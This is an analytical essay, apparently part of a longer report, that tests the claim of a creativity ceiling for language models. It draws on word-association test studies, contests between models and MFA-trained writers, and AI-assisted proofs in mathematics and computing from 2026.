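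The University of Toronto describes the gap as widening towards the top. It would widen whatever the models scored, because the top tenth of any group has a higher average than the top quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, the average for the top half is at about the 79th percentile of all people, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still be below that average. The average for the top tenth is at about the 96th percentile.

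At a temperature of 1.5, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores, and it repeated itself less. Asking it to choose words with varied origins also raised its score. The comparison with the best people is also uneven, because the researchers selected the highest human scores but averaged all of a model's answers.

The researchers also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, a small open model, write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. They scored the texts with a program that measures how much the words in a text differ in meaning. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three. Human haikus from a poetry website and human synopses from a film database scored higher than those by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The researchers had no human stories for comparison.

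The haiku results are weaker evidence than the word scores. The people who posted haikus were probably more practised than the people who took the word test. Their poems also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject of a haiku, which may have raised their scores. The scoring program rewards distance in meaning, so it cannot distinguish a bold poem from one that ignores the form.

### Have the scores risen since 2023?

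Jennifer Haase, Paul Hanel and Sebastian Pokutta tested 14 models in February and March 2025 for *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* Each model did the word task 100 times and also did the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork. The table gives six of the models' average percentiles among people who had taken the same tests.

| Model | Word task (percentile) | Alternative uses (percentile) |
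|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 82 | 71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (7B) | 23 | 72 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini were the two best models at finding uses for objects and among the three worst at naming unrelated words. How a model compares with people therefore depends heavily on the test.

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. They mainly compared their results with those of Cropley, who gave GPT-4 the word task in 2023. GPT-4 averaged about the 83rd percentile, far above GPT-4o's 43rd. But GPT-4o is a different model rather than an improved version of GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly equalled GPT-4's earlier result. On the uses task, the 2025 models' originality averaged 3.67, against 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023. With only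 five objects to compare, the difference just missed statistical significance, so scores on this task may have risen.

Individual answers varied much more than the averages, ranging on the word task from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. GPT-4.5, one of the stronger models, fell below the human average in 6 of its 100 attempts. The University of Essex reported that only 0.28% of answers reached the top tenth. That figure comes from the uses task, which had a human sample of only 151 people.

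In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared models by size instead of age. They gave the word task to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose sizes the researchers had to estimate. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. Plot summaries for 250 real films showed the same pattern.

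According to the published coefficients, the researchers' fitted curve for the word scores peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and then falls. This is weak evidence of a maximum, because a quadratic curve has to turn somewhere. Zhuo and colleagues suggest several reasons why the scores level off: developers may be running out of new human text, the largest models use only some of their parameters at a time, and further training may make answers more conventional. Developers could change at least the last two without giving up next-token prediction.

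The evidence that models have become more alike is clearer. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the uses task to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance in meaning between lists of uses from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. The drop was smaller on 100 open-ended requests from real users, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the distance fell every time.

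The researchers take this to mean that models are becoming less creative, but their data don't establish that, because they did not rate the answers or compare them with people's. Models could become more alike because they have all learned to give better answers. The researchers also treated each list of uses as one text and did not control for its length, so some of the change could reflect a shared format. The study does show that asking several companies' models for ideas brings less variety than it once did.

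### Models from 2026 against the best people

Models have outscored people on average since the first year of ChatGPT's popularity. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, compared how well three chatbots and 256 people thought of alternative uses for objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because people gave some poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or beat the chatbots'.

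Later studies mostly agree that the best people outscore models, but not on how models compare with the average person. Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, used chains of associated words, such as "rock", "stone", "pebble", "beach". Leading models did about as well as ordinary people, but the highest human score was 0.850 and the highest model score was 0.825. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* reports that models did not outscore people on average on the Divergent Association Task, and that people led among the highest scores.

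*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review, finds that models score higher than the average person in most comparisons, with leads of 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average model score would be at the 69th percentile with the smallest lead and above the 99th with the largest. Part of the lead depends on how many ideas a model lists.

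*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of recent models against the best people. The researchers set five tasks: finding unusual uses, proposing scientific ideas, solving design problems, completing metaphors and writing a short story. After they removed invalid entries, 201 people and 80 models remained. The best person scored higher than the best model, though the leading models came close. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led the researchers' wider benchmark, which combines 67 sets of creative tasks.

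The best human score depends on how many people take the test, so it isn't a fixed level for models to reach. The best of 201 people is probably near the 99.5th percentile, and the best of 100,000 would score higher. The scores also came from programs that measure novelty and variety, not from judges who might have valued a plain but moving story.

When Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective", scores rose on average by 1.4 times the standard deviation of the change across models. Letting models reason before answering, tested on ten models, raised scores by only 0.34 on the same measure. Across both instructions, 99.4% of the 2,700 answers passed a validity check, so novelty can rise considerably before answers stop making sense. But a valid answer may still be less useful than a conventional one, so the result doesn't show that answers became more novel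 without losing usefulness.

### Do the tests measure creativity?

The Divergent Association Task rewards novelty but barely measures effectiveness. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Divergent Creativity* by comparing models with a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary-like database. They replaced GloVe with a newer measure of the distance between words that is less sensitive to rare words. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Most models scored higher when the researchers told them to maximise their score, which suggests that familiarity with the test helps.

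The researchers therefore designed a version in which each of the ten nouns must relate to a cue word as well as differ from the others. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model's novelty counts only if its words are, on average, closer to the cue than random words. Smaller models often did best on this version. More advanced ones chose words that fitted the cue more closely but differed less from one another. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful has made their answers more appropriate and less novel.

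This looks like Cropley's trade-off, but the scoring method creates part of it. Words that are all close to the same cue cannot be very far from one another. If a is the average similarity between seven words and the cue, geometry sets a limit on their novelty:

maximum novelty = 117 × (1 - a²)

At an average similarity of 0.5, novelty can be at most about 88, and at 0.7, at most about 60. The limit is the same for people and models. It is a curve shaped like N = 1 - E², which allows higher creativity scores than Cropley's straight line.

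A test that leaves out effectiveness could still be useful if it predicted creative work. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, checked this by comparing 55 models' test scores with their results on seven benchmarks. The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, with correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 on three writing benchmarks. The link remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and reasoning. Language models judged two of those benchmarks and ordinary users judged the third, so the task may predict what those judges like rather than what a professional editor would.

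The Remote Associates Test, another well-known test, was a weaker guide to writing ability. It asks for a word that connects three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". Models that scored higher on it also tended to write better, but mostly because more capable models did better at both.

None of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers would be when it was given the same request repeatedly. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task, yet it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40 of its answers, even at a temperature of 2. Across five pairs of models, training to follow instructions raised the average score on the task from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of different words used across 40 answers from 296 to 97.

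Even among people, the evidence that such tests predict creative achievement is modest. Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.32 to 0.51 between scores on the word task and the alternative uses test, and of about 0.2 between alternative uses scores and people's own reports of their creative achievements. Alternative uses scores therefore account for only about 4% of the differences in reported achievement. They also wrote a simple program that chose words by looking up the distances between them. It scored 94.1 on the word task, while people averaged 78.4 and models 81.1.

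### Is the gap at the top a ceiling?

Cropley's formula does not predict that models will score below the best people on the word task. Its straight-line trade-off allows a model any level of novelty as long as effectiveness falls, and the task hardly measures effectiveness. If anything, a model whose answers made no sense should score very well, as the random nouns did. The gap at the top must have some other cause, such as models' tendency to reuse the same few words. A model that outscored everyone would not refute Cropley either, since a short program can get a very high score without creating anything.

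The strongest evidence for Cropley's claim here is that the best people were still ahead in July 2026, almost three years after Koivisto and Grassini's study, although models had improved greatly at other tasks. That is a good reason to doubt that general progress automatically brings exceptional originality, but it is not evidence of a fixed limit, because most of the studies compare averages, the leading models were close behind in the latest comparison, and changing the instructions could raise scores substantially. The 2024 preprint mentions "a ceiling that current LLMs still fail to surpass", but this ceiling is the level of highly creative people, not a mathematical limit on models. The finding that models score above average but below the best people therefore applies to particular models on particular tests.

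These tests also don't establish where amateur work ends and professional work begins. Someone who scores in the top tenth at naming unrelated words may never have written a publishable story. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues think it plausible that writers, poets and editors are common among the highest scorers, but they had no information about anyone's occupation.

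## How models compare with professional writers

Cropley places the limit on language models where professional work begins, so the most direct test is to compare models with people who write at about that level. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared three models with 28 trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Expert readers clearly preferred the writers' work when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on the books of the author it had to imitate, the experts preferred the model's writing, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

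### A contest in 50 styles

All but one of the writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for creative writers in the United States. Almost all had published fiction in literary magazines, and several have since signed contracts with major publishers. In the Four C model, Pro-c is the level of a published author, so most of them would count as early-career professionals.

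The writers were asked to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, from Ernest Hemingway to Han Kang. The instructions for each author contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. Three people imitated each author, and they were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, were given the same instructions.

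Readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the better-written passage to judge quality and the closer imitation to judge style, for which they were also shown the author's own passage. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States.

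For the second part of the contest, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage used in the contest out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new passage, which competed against all three human passages for that author.

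*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports its results by majority vote, with three experts and five general readers for each pair.

| Pairs in which most readers chose AI | Experts, quality | Experts, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a prompt only | 17.3% | 28.0% | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 62.2% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 80.0% |

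The experts chose the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but chose the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Part of that change comes from leaving the other two models out of the fine-tuning comparison, but GPT-4o alone improved even more. Experts preferred its passage in 12% of pairs when it had only a prompt and in about 60% after fine-tuning.

The two papers describe one experiment, so their results should not count as two findings. Both use the same 28 writers, 150 human passages and 30 fine-tuned models, and both report identical figures for agreement among the experts. They differ mainly in their general readers and method of counting. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used 131 general readers. An early version of the other paper also used 131, but its latest version has 516.

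Chakrabarty and colleagues count individual choices instead of majorities. They estimate that an expert would choose the fine-tuned model's passage with a probability of 0.74 for style and 0.58 for quality. A majority vote makes the same preference look stronger. If three readers choose independently, each with a probability p of choosing AI, the chance that AI wins the vote is:

3p²(1 - p) + p³

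With p at 0.58, that is 0.62, which matches the majority result.

The researchers also report the preference for style as an odds ratio of 8.16, which describes the same result as 0.74. At 0.74, the odds of choosing the AI passage are 0.74 to 0.26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 0.26 to 0.74, or about 0.35. The first figure is roughly eight times the second.

The experts' preference is much less certain on quality than on style. The 95% confidence interval for quality runs from about 52% to 63%, so the true preference could be very slight. In the early version of the paper, which pooled expert and general readers, fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 23 of the 30 authors, but the lead was statistically clear for only 10. Each model also wrote only one passage, so one unusually good or bad passage could decide the result for an author.

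### Do readers prefer what is easy to read?

General readers preferred the AI passages for quality even when the models had only a prompt, perhaps because they valued easy reading. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that, in their written explanations, these readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is famous for very long sentences. The experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view and the imagery, and more often quoted lines as evidence.

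If general readers mostly reward clarity, their votes measure effectiveness more than novelty. These readers also agreed little with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was between 0.07 and 0.22 among the 131 general readers and between 0.41 and 0.67 among the experts.

Ease of reading explains the experts' change of mind less well. They had marked down the prompted models for clichés and over-explanation, and the same experts judged the fine-tuned model. Still, one expert later wondered whether he or she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and had missed something newer.

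Two larger surveys also found that the public likes AI fiction. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories. In the published study, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

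The researchers told some readers that a person had written the story they read and told others that AI had, whether or not this was true. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. This supports the prediction, which follows from Holyoak's view, that people will think less of art they attribute to a machine.

In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who knew more about fiction did no better, but people with more experience of AI did. Weisberg suspects that readers like AI stories partly because the stories are more direct and usually state their themes openly. With only three human and three AI stories, one unusually good or weak story could also account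 for differences of 6% and 8%.

The second survey was a *New York Times* quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI writing. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the journalists made the five pairs by giving Claude Opus 4.5 each human passage and asking it to write its own version in its own voice. Readers split evenly over the passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*.

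Claude therefore only had to rewrite passages whose subject and plan came from a published author. The quiz shows that many people enjoy prose by a model newer than those in the MFA contest, but not that the model could have come up with the passages itself. The quiz's readers also chose to take part, and most presumably had no training in judging fiction.

### Imitating an author and inventing something new

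The fine-tuned models in the MFA contest had help with both content and style. In the imitations of Marilynne Robinson, for example, one human passage and the AI passage both describe the craving for a berry, the disappearance of a woman called Sylvie, and a statue of a woman unlike Lot's wife. These details came from the summary of Robinson's own passage. An expert admired the AI's line about Sylvie's absence, "a thing so full of longing it became a presence of its own". The model produced that wording, but it was developing Robinson's idea in a voice learned from her books.

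Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that such a task still requires originality, because a summary leaves the writer to choose the words, sentence structure and narrative framing. This is reasonable, and the human writers worked under the same restrictions. But the contest could not test whether a model can invent a premise, a character or a style of its own. It also did not test the writers at what they do best. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that people with MFA training may not be especially good mimics, and that payment may not have brought out their best work.

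The model also had far more material to learn from. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt, although the human writers may already have known the authors' books well. The researchers left the original passages, including Robinson's, out of the quality contest because judges might have recognised them or found them online. The fine-tuned model therefore beat early-career writers at imitating Robinson, but the contest did not test whether it writes as well as she does.

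Some styles were hard to copy. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon gives the example of Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction mixes internet slang with transgressive jokes and sudden changes of tone. The fine-tuned model's prose was fluent but didn't sound much like him. Dhillon thinks this is partly because he has published fewer books, which left less text for training.

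After the contest, the researchers told the writers which of their preferred passages AI had written, and interviewed 21 of the writers. One had often heard that AI could only produce clichés, but now considered it "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny", at least line by line. Another said creative writing also needs an insight that produces something completely new. Several decided that the value of writing lies in the process and the writer's intentions, a position close to Holyoak's and Runco's.

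Models have also competed with professionals at writing stories from scratch. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a blind test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence. He posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by AI and four by well-known, award-winning authors. The 964 voters preferred the AI stories and could not reliably tell them from the human ones. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories did slightly better, but with so few readers and stories, this is weak evidence.

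Lawrence's test answers the complaint about imitation better, since the professionals wrote original stories and still lost. However, his voters rated the stories for quality rather than novelty, so a conventional story told clearly could have beaten a more inventive one, particularly at a length that leaves little room to develop an unusual idea. Holyoak's two expert readers, by contrast, thought GPT-5's poem was conventional and preferred his.

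Studies that examine plots directly find AI fiction less original than human fiction. *StoryScope* (2026), by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, compares the narrative choices in human and AI stories. AI narrators explained the theme 77% of the time, compared with 52% for human narrators. The AI stories tended to follow a single line of events with few loose ends, while people used more flashbacks and other jumps in time. A person's mystery might open at the funeral and work back through several decades, while an AI's would go from the first clue to the solution. The human stories also used a wider range of narrative features.

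*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes an even narrower pattern that Rettberg and Wigers found in 11,800 stories. In most of them, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising community events. All the stories came from one model and one prompt, so they show how strongly that model favours this plot but not whether other models would write it too.

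These results help explain why AI stories are popular. A narrator who states the theme makes a story easier to understand, which could please the general readers in the Villanova study but disappoint an editor. AI writing can therefore win polls even if it is "expected and unsurprising", as Cropley complains. But the plot studies describe typical stories, not the best a model can write. Experts did not judge original stories by a fine-tuned model in any of these contests.

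### From passages to books

A short passage barely tests whether a writer can keep a story coherent. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) makes this objection to the *New York Times* quiz and predicts that people would, for now, do better than models on longer pieces. The objection also applies to the MFA contest. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that their results support no conclusions about long texts, and that models could not yet write a coherent long work unaided.

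In the University of Michigan interview, Dhillon said he was fairly confident that a model could keep up an author's voice over a longer text, because a voice becomes apparent quickly. He thought plot, pacing and character development over tens of thousands of words would be harder, and said his group was studying this next. For now, he thought the most realistic method was for a person to plan the book and edit each scene as the model wrote it. A novel made this way would fall outside Cropley's claim, which covers only work that AI produces unaided.

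Book sales offer some indirect evidence about complete works. Chakrabarty also studied more than 14,000 self-published titles. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, reports that books with signs of AI generation sold less well than those by human authors. Lower quality could explain this, but sales also depend on advertising, the author's reputation and the effort put into the cover. The study could also have missed AI books without such signs.

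Cropley says that a model will never reach professional standards, and his formula makes no allowance for length. One original short story of professional quality, written by a model working alone, would therefore refute his claim, even if models cannot write good novels.

### The same mechanism with different training

Fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities but not its architecture, so a fine-tuned GPT-4o still writes by next-token prediction. On Cropley's account, its creativity ceiling should therefore have been 0.25 both before and after fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model wrote a single passage for the contest, so the researchers did not pick the best of many drafts, and they did not edit the result.

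The fine-tuned model poses a difficulty for Cropley because it overtook writers who had already published professionally. A large improvement alone would be compatible with a fixed ceiling if the prompted model was well below it. Cropley could reply that the judges were rating quality rather than creativity. A faithful imitation may be very effective but hardly novel, and so score close to 0 on his formula. But the human imitations would then score low for the same reason, and the contest would not be evidence for or against the ceiling.

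That reply is a better defense of the 0.25 figure than of his statement that models can "never reach professional or expert standards". In these writers' own opinion, a model can now write a page of prose to their standard.

The contest also suggests that next-token prediction does not make bland writing unavoidable, because fine-tuning on a few books, which is also next-token training, removed much of the blandness. Dhillon says the experts disliked the prompted passages for their over-explained emotions and stock metaphors. Pangram, an automatic detector, identified 97% of those passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly Pangram marked a passage as AI, the less likely the experts were to choose it. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect, which largely disappeared after fine-tuning.

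Cropley's argument assumes that the words to which a model gives a high probability are also the words a reader expects. This isn't true of a model fine-tuned on Robinson's novels, which gives a high probability to phrases that would be typical of her but surprising from almost anyone else. It can therefore choose likely words and still avoid the obvious ones. However, the model learned this kind of phrasing from Robinson. It could not learn to write as freshly in a style that nobody has used before by the same method, because there would be no books in that style to train on.

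## AI discoveries in mathematics and computing as a test of the ceiling

In the contests between models and writers, effectiveness meant whatever the judges preferred. Mathematicians have a firmer standard, because a proof is either correct or has a gap, and a computer program can often check it. Originality is also easier to establish. If specialists have looked for a proof for decades without finding one, the first correct proof is new. It therefore meets both requirements of the standard definition of creativity, and finding it is at least professional-level work.

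A correct proof should also exceed Cropley's ceiling easily. Its effectiveness is 1, so its creativity score equals its novelty, and any novelty above 0.25 is enough. Cropley's straight line rules this out only by giving every completely effective product a novelty of 0. A model's proof of a famous conjecture would then score 0 for creativity, the same as a copied homework exercise.

### Two open problems in optimisation

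Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. A bakery might want the mix of bread and cake that earns the most from a fixed supply of flour and oven time. Each limit cuts off some possible plans along a flat boundary, and the plans that remain form a flat-sided shape called a polyhedron. If a best plan exists, there is one at a corner of this shape. The simplex method, a standard way to find such a corner, moves along the edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better.

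In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch proposed that, for a shape with n faces in d dimensions, n - d steps along its edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other. For a cube, which has six faces and three dimensions, the limit is three steps, and opposite corners are exactly three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then asked whether any polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, could serve as a limit instead. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that her colleagues disagreed about this "polynomial Hirsch conjecture" and that most would not have bet either way.

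On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof describing shapes in which the longest necessary walk grows faster than any polynomial. It passed Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot always be fast. Huiberts expects little practical effect. She repeats a chatbot's estimate that the smallest of these shapes has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real simplex programs also use tricks such as slightly shifting the limits, which she and her colleagues had already proved can make the method fast.

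OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming on the same day. Researchers already had efficient methods, beginning with Leonid Khachiyan's use of the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. If the bakery weighed its flour to the milligram instead of the kilogram, the calculation might need more steps. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the number of quantities and constraints, however many digits the data has.

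Mathematicians had already given these problems attention. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he ran an open online collaboration on the Hirsch problem in 2010. In 2015 he started another on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns of overlap in large families of sets. Neither group settled its problem, but OpenAI's November papers settled both.

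People posed the problems and developed the mathematics around them, and an unnamed internal model at OpenAI produced the papers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing time the work took or how far its researchers steered the model. The disproof is plainly original and effective, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the model produced it unaided.

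### The cheapest network

Another November result has a clearer account of who did what. Suppose an engineer has to connect a thousand villages by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest network that joins them all is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to consider the links from cheapest to most expensive, adding each one unless the villages it joins are already connected. This always works, but sorting the links takes longer than reading them once.

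Computer scientists wanted an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had one that relied on random choices, but the best one without randomness was slower by a very slowly growing factor, which stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found one without this slowdown. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the problem had been open for decades and that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

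Khanna and his co-authors write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the algorithm and simplified the explanation, but only after OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had found the ideas that made the paper worth publishing. This is the most damaging of the November results for Cropley, because the people best placed to take credit for the ideas gave it to a model.

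In other papers from that month, people and models shared the work differently. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about choosing a network of this kind without overloading any one link. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of the algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard, and the authors simplified both. In *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), the author began with a partial proof, for networks in which every point is linked to every other, and GPT-6 Astra extended it to all networks. For a second result, the author suggested the approach after a conversation with another researcher, and the model's role was closer to that of a capable colleague developing someone else's idea.

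### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the month had much more human help. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below a given number. For one million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number, and the square root of one million is 1,000. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 and that the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof.

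On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, which concerns patterns such as the primes that end in 7. The next day, volunteers certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the code states the hypothesis correctly, that it runs without errors, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

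Alpöge describes a long collaboration with Claude that he led at first. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation for prime numbers. Claude then moved ahead of him, partly in areas of mathematics he says he has not mastered. Their method descends from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related but easier statement. That proof depends on how many times over a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for one in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for the primes up to X, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. The suggestion amazed Alpöge, and then he could not see what else the answer could have been. Zou and Xu similarly describe the best choices in fiction as unlikely at first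 and almost unavoidable afterwards.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects to reports that AI solved the problem alone, arguing that current AI could not have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That makes the proof weak evidence about what AI can do unaided, although Claude's contribution was well beyond an amateur's. Marcus's objection has less force against OpenAI's earlier results. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

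### New ideas or old ones rearranged?

Cropley thinks current models are tied to patterns in past work. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio finds most of the last 50 years of number theory in the Riemann proof. The proof is a new combination because it joins so many fields for the first time, though a sceptic could say that these proofs only rearrange what mathematicians already knew.

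Moshkovitz provides evidence of a different kind of novelty in OpenAI's October results, which included a proof of the unique games conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately, and she had worked for many years towards a proof. In her first reactions, published by Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she said she thought the paper was horribly written and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. But she also wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", based on a recursive construction unlike the codes that specialists had been using. Since she disliked the paper, she had no reason to exaggerate its originality.

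In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) compares the Riemann proof to "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human expert playing that move at about one in 10,000, but its search found that the move was strong. Although AlphaGo was not a language model, it shows how a machine that has learned from human examples can find a move that is both improbable and effective, provided it has another way to judge moves.

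AI output shows signs of homogeneity even at this level. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP are different, a conjecture about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad - bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, and the conjecture says that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson wrote that, from the little he understood so far, the two proofs seemed to use similar techniques. This may be because the companies' models generate similar ideas, or because the problem has few workable solutions.

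### Solving a problem and understanding it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark for AI. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but described solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

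This matters for the ceiling because, if the purpose of a proof is to explain why something is true, a correct proof that nobody can follow is only partly effective. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) has drafted a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The guide relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

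Even so, such a proof would have to lose a great deal of effectiveness to fall under the ceiling. If its novelty is 0.9, its effectiveness would have to be below 0.28. Someone who values only understanding might rate it that low, but would then have to mark down every human proof that only a few specialists can follow.

Understanding can also come after the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than 1/200 the length of the original. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) describes how people turned a model's solution into a general method. GPT-6 Astra had refuted a conjecture with very little guidance, by showing that one elaborate function had the right properties. The authors repeatedly simplified the proof until they saw the technique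 behind it, then wrote a short new proof from scratch. When they gave the technique back to the model, it found a way to strengthen the result. The model solved the problem first, but most of the understanding came from the authors, as one would expect from the medallists' argument.

### Where answers are harder to test

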